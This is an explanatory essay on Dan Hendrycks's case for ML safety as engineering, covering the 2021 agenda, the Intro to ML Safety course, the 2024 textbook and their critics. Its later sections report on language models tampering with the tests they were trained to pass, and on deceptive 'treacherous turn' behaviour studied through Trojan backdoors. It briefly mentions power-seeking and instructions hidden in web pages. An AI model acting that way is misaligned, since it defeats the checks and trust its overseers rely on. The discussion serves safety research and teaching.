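# Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety and the case for teaching machine learning safety as engineering

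## Why do Hendrycks and his co-authors say safety belongs inside machine learning?

Machine learning (ML) is a way of building software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Language models, image classifiers and the vision systems of self-driving cars are all built this way. ML safety is research on preventing such systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, malicious use or the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Since 2021 the American computer scientist Dan Hendrycks has argued that this is ordinary technical work for ML researchers, and that the field should treat it as part of building any system.

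Hendrycks has made the case in a paper, a course and a textbook. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is a research agenda for working ML researchers, written with co-authors at Google, OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. The course, Intro to ML Safety, followed in 2022 for students who already know some deep learning, the branch of ML that trains many-layered neural networks. The textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, came out in 2024 and requires no technical training.

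Hendrycks (2023) wrote the Montreal AI Ethics Institute a summary of the agenda, also titled *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. By then he had finished his doctorate at Berkeley and become director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. As a student he had considered going into proprietary trading to give away his earnings, but Bastian Stern, who later worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, advised him to work on AI instead. He went into AI to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He has explained why the 2021 paper barely mentions this motive.

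### The argument of the 2021 paper

In a 1984 report on aircraft for the US Department of Defense, F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller observed that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Hendrycks and his co-authors infer that safety work is less effective when it starts late, because unsafe choices are by then built into the design. They point to the Internet, which its designers built as an academic tool without considering security, and which decades of patches have still not made secure. They also argue that safety methods need to be tested over time as well as reviewed by experts. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map passed peer review and stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw.

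The 75% figure looks about right for engineered systems. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) places 70 to 90% of safety-relevant design decisions in concept development, requirements definition and architectural design. But a lot depends on what counts as early. In *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development* (2017), Tan, Otto and Wood traced design defects at an aerospace company that builds drones, measuring cost rather than safety. Decisions made before the company froze the design accounted for 86% of expected programme cost, but those made before it froze the basic concept accounted for only 34%. Early choices could still be changed, and the company revised more than half of its concept-phase decisions, but rework cost over ten times as much when a mistake was caught late.

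A larger gap in the argument is that Frola and Miller wrote about aircraft programmes, while Hendrycks and colleagues apply the figure to a research field, which has no design freeze. Developers keep training new models and could in principle change course with each one. The Internet is better evidence because its early choices constrained everyone who later built on it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the methods software engineers use to build safety in early will not carry over to machine learning. A programmer can read ordinary code and patch the faulty line, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the huge set of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell from reading them what the network will do. Testing it on some cases reveals little about the others. The network also has no separate modules, so the cause of an error is hard to locate and a short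 patch will not remove it. Larger models pick up abilities that their designers did not plan. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gained the ability to do arithmetic as it grew, without explicit training in it. Safety methods for electromechanical hardware had already failed to cover the new problems that software brought, and Hendrycks and his colleagues expect software safety methods to fall short in the same way for machine learning.

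The work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, supports this diagnosis. In *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, she warns that older approaches are becoming less effective and that software and autonomy bring new causes of accidents. But she wants engineers to respond by designing controls over the behaviour of the whole system, from the top down, instead of concentrating on the reliability of each component. On her view, an ML researcher who makes a model more reliable is improving a component. So one can agree that the old methods fail and still think safety is a job for systems engineers. The best reply is that some of the tools those engineers need, such as an alarm for hidden behaviour in a network's weights, don't exist yet, and inventing them is an ML problem.

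Hendrycks and his co-authors use the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that demand from customers and regulators does not always make companies put safety first. They say Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep up with competitors and pressured inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They add that strong regulation almost always comes after a catastrophe, and that lobbying or the fear of falling behind other countries can delay it further. They consider regulation integral to safe deployment but insufficient on its own.

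The example is still awkward for them, because aviation has one of the most developed safety professions in the world and commercial pressure overrode it. A large community of safety researchers evidently doesn't guarantee safety. But the authors can fairly claim that research makes safety cheaper. If safety methods are cheap and ready to use, a company gains less by skipping them, and a regulator can demand more without having to invent the remedy. This is why the paper's appendix emphasizes people so heavily. Its proposed strategy includes a trained workforce, a research community, shared protocols such as red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults), and alliances between universities, companies and government. The authors write that success depends on a large and capable research community, whichever problems turn out to matter most.

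### The comparison with bridges

Hendrycks and colleagues close their paper by asking ML researchers to build a safety culture like the one in bridge engineering. People who commission a bridge take its safety for granted and expect the engineers to have worked on it from the first drawing.

The comparison with bridge building gives ML researchers a sound goal but is a much weaker guide to what they can do now. Preventing collapse is part of a bridge designer's job. Bridge engineers have settled codes, well-understood loads and a long record of how bridges fail, so they can calculate before construction whether a span will hold. Much of the 2021 paper is a list of reasons why nobody could do that for a neural network. Attackers also search for weak points in malware detectors and other ML systems, which seldom happens to bridges. Public authorities enforce the bridge codes, so the builders'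 culture of safety is partly a product of law. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want ML researchers to wait for laws before making safety part of their work.

New bridges can also behave in ways their builders didn't expect. London's Millennium Bridge, which Tan and colleagues include in a list of ten well-known design defects, swayed under its first crowds in 2000 because the design had not allowed for sideways vibration. When a design is new, then, the difference in predictability between bridges and neural networks is one of degree. But the bridge's engineers could identify the cause, fit dampers and reopen it. According to the 2021 paper, engineers lack that ability to locate faults when they work with neural networks.

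According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accidents in complex systems, even though engineers usually cannot predict every scenario. They can replace a hazardous material, cut needless complexity, decouple parts, or add monitoring and interlocks. Some of these measures transfer to ML fairly easily, since developers can put monitors and interlocks around a model they do not understand. Decoupling the parts inside a network is harder. By 2022 Hendrycks preferred lessons that recur across many hazardous technologies to an analogy with any single one.

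### How to win over a research field

Soon after the paper appeared, Hendrycks wrote in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest for people who work on getting AI systems to pursue the right goals, that its purpose was to make the case for safety to the broader ML research community. He wanted more than a third of that community to work on safety, and to treat AI at least as seriously as nuclear engineers treat the safety of power plants. But when he went through the papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main ML conferences, by hand, he counted only about 2% as related to safety.

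Hendrycks wanted many more researchers to work on safety because he thought reliable systems come from many small improvements, more than a few devoted people can supply. Most existing safety work came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and he thought that group was far too small. He planned to offer other researchers interesting problems and try to make safety work prestigious, because he did not expect "alignment philosophy arguments" to recruit them. He also thought that agendas about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, would not attract enough people. He expected researchers who got used to reducing existing risks to be easier to interest in unfamiliar ones later, and he told the alignment community to stop sneering at people who worked on near-term problems.

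For this reason, Hendrycks and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" in the paper and either hinted at existential risk or wrote of "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks was more explicit with the newsletter's readers. He told them that anomaly detection, which the paper presents as a way to warn operators and catch misuse, could also help to expose engineered microorganisms or deceptive AI systems. Work on backdoors, where a secret trigger makes a model misbehave, could prepare researchers for a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave.

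In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author developed these remarks into *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that includes a theory of how ML researchers choose their work. They argue that the field makes progress on what it can measure, so an interesting problem needs a metric before many people will work on it. Money alone will not persuade the best researchers, many of whom care more about whether a problem is novel. Warnings from outsiders who have contributed little to ML will not persuade them either, so Hendrycks and his co-author advise anyone who wants to be heard to keep a high ratio of contributions to complaints.

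The posts also improve the argument for starting early. A new ML method sometimes makes most of the older ones worthless, so a safety technique from the late 2000s would probably have been useless by 2022. But datasets, research habits and trained people stay useful when methods change. More safety researchers in 2009 would have meant more professors and students in the subject a decade later. This is a more believable reason to start early than the 75% figure, because it does not assume that a research field develops like an aircraft programme.

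Expanding the field carries a risk that the newsletter note had not discussed. Safety research can make models more capable as a side effect, which the posts call a capabilities externality, and thousands of new researchers could add to this effect. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore ask researchers to show by measurement that a safety method does not also raise general ability. They prefer work on honesty (a model asserts only what it holds to be true) to work on truthfulness, because truthfulness also requires accuracy, and improving a model's accuracy makes it more capable.

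The posts also take from Leveson the view that a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it should be treated as one system, and that safety culture is the most important thing to fix. In *Complex Systems*, a chapter of the textbook, Hendrycks (2024) continues this line of thought by discussing interventions that have unintended side effects.

### Did the strategy hide its motive?

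Hendrycks and his co-author wrote that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They put the full discussion in a newsletter and on a forum where many readers already shared the worry. An ML professor who read only the paper would not have learned that existential risk was its lead author's main concern.

Hendrycks and his co-authors did little to hide their concern about long-term risks, however. The paper's definition of ML safety stresses those risks, the text names self-preservation and power-seeking as goals that might emerge in AI systems, and the appendix ranks problems partly by how far progress would reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe. The stated reasons, from car crashes to cyberattacks, are real and enough to justify the research, so a researcher who takes up anomaly detection to catch intruders has not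 been tricked. Hendrycks also published his reasons for the wording, where colleagues could find them.

The practical problems seem more serious than the dishonesty. People who join because the research is interesting will keep following their interest, even when the work no longer bears on catastrophe. *Pragmatic AI Safety* concedes this and calls for researchers and funders who do care about existential risk to watch over the field and keep its work relevant, which is hard to reconcile with an open invitation to everybody else. Keeping quiet about extinction also prolongs the taboo that prompted the silence, because a worried researcher who hears no colleague mention the subject will conclude that it is disreputable. Hendrycks soon abandoned this reticence. In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and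 many leading researchers signed it.

### What actually drew researchers in

Machine learning researchers probably took up alignment mainly because it became useful, rather than because it was interesting or prestigious. Alignment offers the kind of foundational puzzle scientists are supposed to love, yet for years few ML researchers worked on it out of curiosity, and students who wanted to often had professors who thought it a waste of time. That changed with large language models. GPT-3 could do much more than most users could get out of it, and methods that closed the gap had obvious commercial value. Within a few years, researchers who had dismissed the alignment problem treated it as a central technical one, though they often added that it posed no existential risk. The evidence for this account is people's recollections rather than survey data, and prestige tends to follow usefulness,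 so the two causes are hard to separate.

Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of peer-reviewed AI safety papers up to November 2023. Annual output had climbed steadily since 2016, five years before Hendrycks and his colleagues published their agenda. Most of the work was practical, and very little of it dealt explicitly with extinction. That fits Hendrycks's bet that present-day problems would attract researchers where AGI could not, but it fits the worry about drift equally well, so publication counts do not settle the question.

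The alignment methods that proved so useful for language models train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Hendrycks had warned in 2022 that learning preferences of this kind ("I like this summary more") has the obvious side effect of making models more capable, because people prefer smarter models. Much of the field's new interest in alignment therefore came through research that he wanted safety researchers to avoid. He had also expected people who worked on familiar risks to start taking stranger ones seriously. From 2021 a growing number of ML researchers did begin to voice fears of extinction, but the models' new abilities seem to have persuaded them more than any work on familiar risks.

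## What does the Intro to ML Safety course teach?

Hendrycks spent about eight months turning the 2021 agenda into a course. According to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* (2022), CAIS hoped the course would become the default starting point for ML researchers and undergraduates who want to do safety work. It opens with lessons from safety engineering, the practice of reducing accident risk in systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. It then covers the agenda's four problem areas and ends with existential risk.

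### The four problem areas

Robustness is a system's ability to withstand attacks and unusual events. A self-driving car has to recognize a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. It also has to ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is rare, but there are many of them, and a single mistake can kill someone. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021 that even petabytes of driving data had not solved the problem.

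Monitoring means finding hazards in a model or its use before they do damage. Suppose a face recognition system controls the door of a building, and an attacker has slipped doctored pictures into its training data. The system works normally, except that it opens the door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Ordinary tests will miss this backdoor because nobody in them wears the jewellery, so researchers need tools that can find the backdoor by examining the network itself.

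In these materials, alignment means reducing the hazards from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Developers usually can't measure what they want, so they train on a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. A model may then do well on the proxy without doing what they want, which researchers call proxy gaming. In one boat-racing game where the proxy was the score, the AI player got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, and never finished the race.

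Systemic safety covers the setting in which people use ML. A well-behaved model is still dangerous if thieves can steal it or hijack the software around it, so the authors want researchers to build ML tools that find and patch insecure code. They also want ML to help leaders forecast events and make decisions. During the Cold War, misunderstandings between governments brought the world close to disaster even though nuclear weapons were reliable technology.

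Two of these names have changed. The 2021 versions of the paper called the fourth area External Safety, but it had become Systemic Safety by the time the course appeared. The third area was Alignment in the 2022 course and in *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML*, the advertisement for the spring 2023 run. It is Control in the Center for AI Safety's undated syllabus, *Introduction to ML Safety*. That syllabus is probably later, because it calls the opening unit Safety Engineering, while the 2022 and spring 2023 materials call it Hazard Analysis. The newer title also appears in Longterm Wiki's *Intro to ML Safety Course*, which preserves part of the course site as it stood in March 2026. Only the third area's label seems to have changed, since CAIS defines both Alignment and Control as reducing the hazards inherent in a model.

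### Lectures, questions and code

The 2022 version had seven sections, with lectures and readings in each.

| Section | Lectures | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction, deep learning review | Written and coding |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition, accident models, black swans (extreme, unprecedented events) | Written |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness, black swan robustness | Written; coding on adversarial robustness |
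| Monitoring | Anomaly detection, interpretable uncertainty, transparency, Trojans (backdoors), emergent behaviour | Written; coding on anomaly detection and on Trojan detection |
| Alignment | Honest models, power aversion (still to come), machine ethics | Written; coding on inconsistencies in models trained on ethics |
| Systemic safety | Decision-making, cyberdefence, cooperative AI | None listed |
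| Existential risk | Overview, possible hazards, safety-capabilities balance, human-AI coevolution (still to come), review | Final reflection |

The coding exercises are mostly in areas where a student can train or probe a network. The announcement listed no assignment for systemic safety, the area closest to institutions and politics.

The Center for AI Safety asks students for a solid background in ML and deep learning. It refers anyone without it to an introductory course at MIT and then to one on deep learning at Michigan or New York University. The spring 2023 run also required multivariable calculus and either linear algebra or introductory statistics. That run took eight weeks at five hours a week. *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program*, the notice for a summer run, listed five to ten hours a week.

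ML Safety Scholars, a summer programme that tried out the course in 2022, spent five of its eight weeks on ML and deep learning before it reached safety. Its students summarized research papers and had to name a strength or weakness that the paper did not mention. Before the safety unit they watched a lecture by Leveson. In discussion they took an everyday problem, such as putting off homework, traced the chain of events behind it, and looked for causes in the wider system that the chain left out. They also had to assess the claim that monitoring is useless because a serious problem would already be an existential catastrophe.

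In one undated copy of the *Intro to ML Safety course notes*, 15 of the 22 lectures had no written notes, and CAIS was asking for volunteers to write them.

### Wet floors and the risk equation

A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm. In the paper's appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues calculate the risk from a hazard by multiplying three quantities:

risk = how common the hazard is × how exposed people or systems are to it × how badly it affects them

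The example is a wet floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office floor is wet for 100 hours a year, that 10 people cross it each hour, and that they lose an average of 0.01 working days to falls per crossing. The risk is 100 × 10 × 0.01, or 10 lost working days a year. A fan that dries the floor twice as fast cuts the wet hours to 50 and the loss to 5 days. Adding warning signs that turn away 80% of the walkers cuts it to 1 day. If those who still cross are young and half as easily hurt, the loss falls to half a day.

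The authors use the fan to represent systemic safety, because it improves the surroundings. The signs represent monitoring, which reduces exposure, and the sturdier walkers represent robustness, which reduces vulnerability. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous. The authors give no wet-floor example of alignment, but a cleaning machine that left no puddles would fit.

Because the factors multiply, the value of each safeguard depends on the others. The signs would save 8 days a year on their own but only 4 once the fan is running.

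An engineer from the oil and gas industry with no work experience in ML took the course about a month after its release and reviewed it in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. He would rather define risk as the probability of an event times its severity, because prevention lowers the probability and recovery lowers the severity. His definition mostly regroups the course's factors. In the office example, the hours the floor is wet and the number of times people cross it together determine how often people fall, and the third factor covers how badly they are hurt. The engineer accepted that the course's definition already contains his.

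His doubts about matching each factor to a research area are harder to answer. Engineers use "exposure" to mean being near a hazard. Monitoring can reveal a hidden hazard, but that alone doesn't move anyone out of danger, just as a warning sign works only if people walk around the puddle. Thomas Woodside, who helped create parts of the course, replied that an anomaly detector could stop an AI system from being used in dangerous situations. That is a fair answer, but the protection then comes from both the detector and the shutdown procedure.

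The engineer also couldn't see how robustness relates to vulnerability, perhaps because the equation can treat the ML system as either vulnerable or hazardous. In the wet floor example, the people walking are vulnerable. In robustness research, the model is vulnerable because an attack or a strange input can make it fail, while in alignment research the model is the hazard. The equation is a useful reminder of where one can intervene, but nobody has the figures to calculate the risk from a language model with it.

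### Three safeguards, one hole

The course also borrows the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering. In this model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Hendrycks and colleagues draw their research areas as slices and argue that safety needs work on all of them.

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of failures, again an invented figure, and do so independently of one another. Of 1,000 failures, the first lets through 100, the second lets through 10 of those, and the third lets through 1. Together they stop 99.9% of failures.

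Now suppose all three safeguards share a weakness, so that the same 50 of the 1,000 failures get past every one of them. Each safeguard still misses 100 in total, so testing them one at a time would show no difference. But at least 50 failures now get through all three, instead of 1. If the safeguards missed exactly the same failures, all 100 would get through, and the second and third safeguards would add no protection.

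Shared weaknesses are likely in ML because developers often build several systems on one large model. According to the 2021 paper, a single compromised model could spread its backdoors to every system built on it. Unlike an accidental hazard such as a wet floor, an attacker also looks for the input that passes every layer. Anyone proposing layered safeguards for an AI system should therefore test them together, against people trying to beat all of them at once.

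The course also teaches the bow tie model, a diagram with the accident at the knot. The left side shows threats and the barriers that prevent them, and the right side shows consequences and recovery measures. The engineer objected that the course had put monitoring on the recovery side. He would move it to the left, because an alarm that detects a wet floor doesn't help someone who has already fallen. He added that an existential catastrophe leaves the right side empty, because nobody recovers from it. This second point seems right, and it means that prevention is the only protection against the risks Hendrycks cares about most.

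The Swiss cheese and bow tie models both treat an accident as a chain of events. The course explains why this approach fails in complex systems and introduces STAMP, Leveson's framework for finding missing controls across the whole organization. The engineer liked the explanation but noticed that the course never used STAMP again. The omission is significant because the assignments are about improving or inspecting single ML models, which in Leveson's view are only components. Still, he thought the engineering approach to ML safety was valuable, and he recognized most of the accident models from his own industry.

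### What a forecast of 70% should mean

People who supervise a model need to know when to trust it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model makes 100 forecasts of rain, each at 70%, it should rain about 70 times. Luck will move the count by a few either way, so 66 or 74 would be no cause for concern. If it rained only 55 times, the model would almost certainly be overconfident, and a supervisor should treat its "70%" as closer to 55%.

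Predictions can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says "70%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. According to the 2021 paper, neural networks are often overconfident, and the greater challenge is to keep them calibrated on data unlike their training data.

The engineer wondered what calibration had to do with safety, since better forecasts can make a model more powerful. But one standard correction, temperature scaling, raises or lowers all of a model's confidence levels together and leaves its first choice unchanged. The model gets as many answers right as before, and the supervisor has a better idea of which ones to check.

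### Building an anomaly detector

One of the two coding assignments in the monitoring section is on anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike those a model was trained to handle. The simplest detector uses an already trained image classifier and flags a picture if the classifier's confidence in its top answer is below a chosen threshold. In an invented example, a classifier trained on handwritten digits gives 98% confidence to a clear 7 but only 41% to its best guess about a photograph of a shoe, so a threshold of 60% would separate them. Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2017 that classifiers tend to be less confident about anomalous inputs.

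They are not reliably less confident, though. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019), Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich improved several existing detectors by also training them on known outliers. Even so, the 2021 paper reported that detectors for large images could not reliably flag unfamiliar kinds of random noise.

Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen anomaly as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In slides for a different course, Dietterich (2021) considered the most relevant measure for safety to be the false alarm rate when the detector's threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. Suppose that rate is 5%, and a system receives 100,000 ordinary inputs and 10 dangerous ones a day. Operators would get about 5,000 false alarms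 and 9 or 10 real ones each day, and the detector's AUROC could still be excellent. They would soon stop checking the alarms, a problem that hospital staff call alarm fatigue.

The engineer doubted that such methods would extend to more general systems, where the line between familiar and unfamiliar data might blur. Woodside answered that training on one set of outliers also helps to catch others. That addresses new kinds of anomaly, but not the difficulty of saying what would count as unfamiliar to a language model trained on much of the Internet.

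### Problems without experiments

CAIS excluded research areas that "don't (yet) have an empirical ML component" because, it said, the course was an introduction to empirical research. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* recommended Richard Ngo's course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, for a conceptual overview. The restriction also suits Hendrycks's plan to recruit ML researchers by offering them problems they can measure.

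The main thing the course leaves out is theory, such as mathematical work on how an ideally rational agent would reason about itself or what would make such an agent accept correction. Someone who thinks safety depends on solving those problems first will find little help in the course.

It also affected subjects that CAIS did want to teach. The course launched without its lecture on reducing power-seeking because there was so little empirical work to cover. Power-seeking is central to many arguments for existential risk, so the amount of existing research was a poor measure of the subject's importance.

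The course also teaches Trojan detection, mainly because Trojans are a stand-in for the treacherous turn that researchers can test. Hendrycks had already linked the two in his newsletter note. The engineer questioned the connection. On the account he cited, a deceptively aligned model has a lasting goal, understands that training is selecting it for a different one, and expects the threat of modification to end. A Trojan is a planted response to a trigger and has none of these features. Woodside replied that both involve a model doing something particular in a particular situation, so tools for finding one might help with the other.

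One advantage of using Trojans as a stand-in for deception is that whoever plants a Trojan knows it is there and can check whether a detector finds it. Researchers have no such check for deception that arises by itself. Good results on Trojans are therefore evidence that a tool can find a planted trigger, but weaker evidence that it could find a hidden goal.

Even the section on existential risk disappointed the engineer. He wanted a step-by-step account of how present systems could lead to a catastrophe, but found general arguments and the opinions of famous people. He later suggested that CAIS might do better to remove the section. A commenter defended its brevity, arguing that some students want only the technical content and that more emphasis on existential risk might put them off. Woodside said the section was unfinished. Hendrycks had made the same compromise in the 2021 paper, and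 it had the same drawback, since students could learn to build a safeguard without a clear account of the disaster it was meant to prevent.

### How the 2021 list has aged

Hendrycks and colleagues rated each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They gave ML for cybersecurity a three for both neglectedness and tractability but only a two for importance. They warned that models trained for hacking could sharply lower the skill an attacker needs, but called the severity of this risk speculative. It is no longer speculative, since language models now find and exploit flaws in real software, and the problem would surely get a three for importance on a revised list.

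Their advice to concentrate on techniques that are "clearly defensive" has held up less well. Their own suggestions include ML that detects vulnerabilities in code and generates unexpected inputs to programs, and attackers can use both. Automatic patching and intrusion detection are easier to call defensive. Whether tools for finding flaws help defenders depends largely on whether defenders get them first and how fast they can install the repairs.

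Proxy gaming got a three for importance, which looks right. Developers have since caught language models tampering with the tests they were trained to write code to pass, much as the boat collected points without finishing the race. The 2021 paper explains why this is hard to stop. When one network scores another's behaviour, training rewards the second for exploiting the scorer's errors, just as an attacker looks for inputs that fool a classifier. The scoring network therefore needs the same kind of robustness as a malware detector.

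The engineer had asked whether a model that games its proxy is simply doing what it was told, in which case a detector would only measure how badly the programmer had specified the goal. Woodside answered that developers often have two proxies, an expensive one, such as asking a large group of people, and a cheap one, such as a network trained to predict their answers. A detector that could flag when the network's predictions were diverging from people's answers, without asking them each time, would be very useful. Much language model training now relies on such cheap proxies, which makes his answer more persuasive than when he gave it.

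The course material has dated faster than the list of problems. The engineer complained in 2022 that many of the robustness techniques seemed specific to image classifiers, and Woodside agreed, though he thought they gave some insight into what general robustness would require. Language models that act on a user's behalf are open to different attacks, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. Hendrycks and his co-authors had already urged researchers in 2021 to look beyond attacks that change an image imperceptibly, because real attackers have no reason to keep their changes that small.

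## Is AI safety an engineering subject, an ethics subject or both?

Taken alone, the course's coding exercises might suggest that Hendrycks wants to teach safety as engineering instead of ethics, and the 2021 paper gives that reading some support. Hendrycks and colleagues "strongly support" research on AI policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, but they leave all four out of the paper and stick to experimental ML because they expect most of their readers to be ML researchers. The paper does not discuss ethics coursework, and Hendrycks does not seem to have taken a public position on it.

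Even so, much of the paper's alignment section is about ethics. For value learning, the authors ask researchers to train models that approximate things people care about but struggle to measure, including wellbeing, fairness and people getting what they deserve. Value clarification covers questions where people have not settled what they want, such as what to do if many of them come to spend more time with chatbots than with each other. The authors accept that answering such questions requires philosophical analysis as well as science.

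Their remedy is to build systems that do the philosophy. They suggest starting with a model that scores highly in the philosophy olympiad, and training others to predict how much influence a philosophy paper will have. The second idea seems weak because influence is a proxy for quality, and they warn at length about optimizing proxies in the same section.

The course includes machine ethics, the attempt to make models recognize moral considerations and act on them, because ML researchers can run experiments on it. The course separates experimental topics from the rest, and some ethics belongs in the experimental group. freeCodeCamp, which provides free programming lessons, put "Machine Learning & Ethics" in the title when it released the lectures, though Class Central's *AI Safety* lists only one lecture of 22 on machine ethics.

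### The 2024 textbook

*AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, describes safety as "more than just a machine learning problem" and as a challenge for society that crosses disciplines. The publisher's page recommends the textbook to upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates.

| Part | Chapter | Pages | Subject |
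|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks (114 pages) | Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | 48 | Malicious use, AI races, organizational failures, rogue AI |
| | Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | 64 | How current systems work, without the mathematics |
| Safety (166 pages) | Single-Agent Safety | 61 | Opaqueness, proxy gaming, attacks, bias |
| | Safety Engineering | 62 | Risk analysis, safety culture, rare disasters |
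| | Complex Systems | 41 | Why AI and societies respond unpredictably to interventions |
| Ethics and Society (214 pages) | Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | 79 | Which goals to give AI systems, and how |
| | Collective Action Problems | 84 | Game theory, competition, cooperation |
| | Governance | 49 | Corporate, national and international rules |

Ethics and Society is the longest part, at about 43% of these pages, but less than half of it is about ethics in the narrow sense. Bias, which many universities would teach under ethics, appears in the Safety part. The Directory of Open Access Books files Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* under artificial intelligence, legal aspects of IT, electrical engineering and automatic control, but not under ethics.

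### Two topics from the book

CAIS chose general frameworks that readers can apply to people, companies and states as well as to AI. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* has a section on "nines of reliability" in its engineering chapter and one on social welfare functions in its ethics chapter. The numbers below are invented.

Engineers count the nines in a success rate. An AI agent that completes 99% of its tasks without a harmful error has two nines, and one that completes 99.9% has three. The number of nines is −log₁₀(probability of failure). Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it removes nine errors in ten, just as going from 90% to 99% does. Over 100 independent tasks, the agent with two nines has a 37% chance of making no harmful error (0.99¹⁰⁰), while the agent with three has a 90% chance.

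A social welfare function combines each person's wellbeing into a single score for the group. An AI agent could use one to choose between three ways of dividing a budget among three people.

| Option | Wellbeing of each person | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 36, 4 | 140 | 18 | 4 |
| B | 49, 49, 25 | 123 | 19 | 25 |
| C | 36, 36, 36 | 108 | 18 | 36 |

A utilitarian adds up wellbeing and chooses A. A prioritarian gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off, here by using the square roots, and chooses B. Someone who follows the maximin rule, usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the worst-off person and chooses C.

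The chapter's next section covers moral uncertainty, and the example shows why readers need it. A person who thinks each rule has a one in three chance of being right cannot simply average the scores, because total wellbeing and square-rooted wellbeing have different units.

The engineering topic looks more objective than the ethics but can depend on it, because somebody has to define a harmful error before the nines can be calculated. If the agent always picks A, a utilitarian will call it perfectly reliable and a follower of maximin will say it fails every time.

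### What changed after 2021

The book includes the 2021 agenda almost unchanged. Its Single-Agent Safety chapter has sections on monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety, followed by one on safety and general capabilities. This material was once the whole subject and now takes up about an eighth of the pages. The book also keeps the agenda's emphasis on catastrophe and opens with it.

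The larger change is that by 2024 the reader has to learn ethics too, along with the incentives and institutions that determine which goals developers pursue. In 2021 moral questions were mostly something for a model to learn. The Center for AI Safety has since made a shorter version for the online platform Coursera. The center says its three modules cover AI's current abilities, the major risks and governance, so neither safety engineering nor machine ethics has its own module.

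The phrase "engineering rather than ethics" therefore describes the textbook poorly. It describes the 2022 course better, though critics from safety engineering would object to calling the course engineering.

### Do AI researchers misapply safety engineering?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers have borrowed terms and techniques from safety engineering but often misapply them. Failure modes and effects analysis, for example, suits hardware parts that fail at random and at measured rates, whereas software fails because of flaws in its design. She also thinks AI researchers confuse alignment with safety. To a safety engineer, alignment is a system requirement, which describes what the system should do for the people who want it. Safety means not harming others, and a system can harm others while doing exactly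 what its owners intended.

Her example is a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users travelling at legal speeds to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could always reach the correct lane before a turn and still cause crashes.

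The charge of confusion only partly fits Hendrycks and his colleagues. They treat alignment as one of four areas and point out that an aligned system could still fail in a freak event or under attack. Khlaaf goes further and denies that alignment is a subset of safety. That seems too strong, because her own account of safety includes harm from failed attempts to carry out the intent, and proxy gaming is such a failure. Her position is more convincing on harm from the intent itself. The textbook's announcement covers the safety of individual systems first and then how to direct them. This order makes sense only if one can judge whether a system is safe before knowing what it is for.

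Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes the related point that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, but its argument applies equally to counting nines. An accurate face recognition system can reliably help a government persecute a minority. Weather models are often wrong, but aviation copes because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

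The best evidence for this view comes from real accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) tests a well-known 2016 list of technical safety problems, which Hendrycks and his colleagues later extended, against real cases. One is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software did not identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and the test driver was looking at a phone. But Uber's managers could review how drivers behaved and rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

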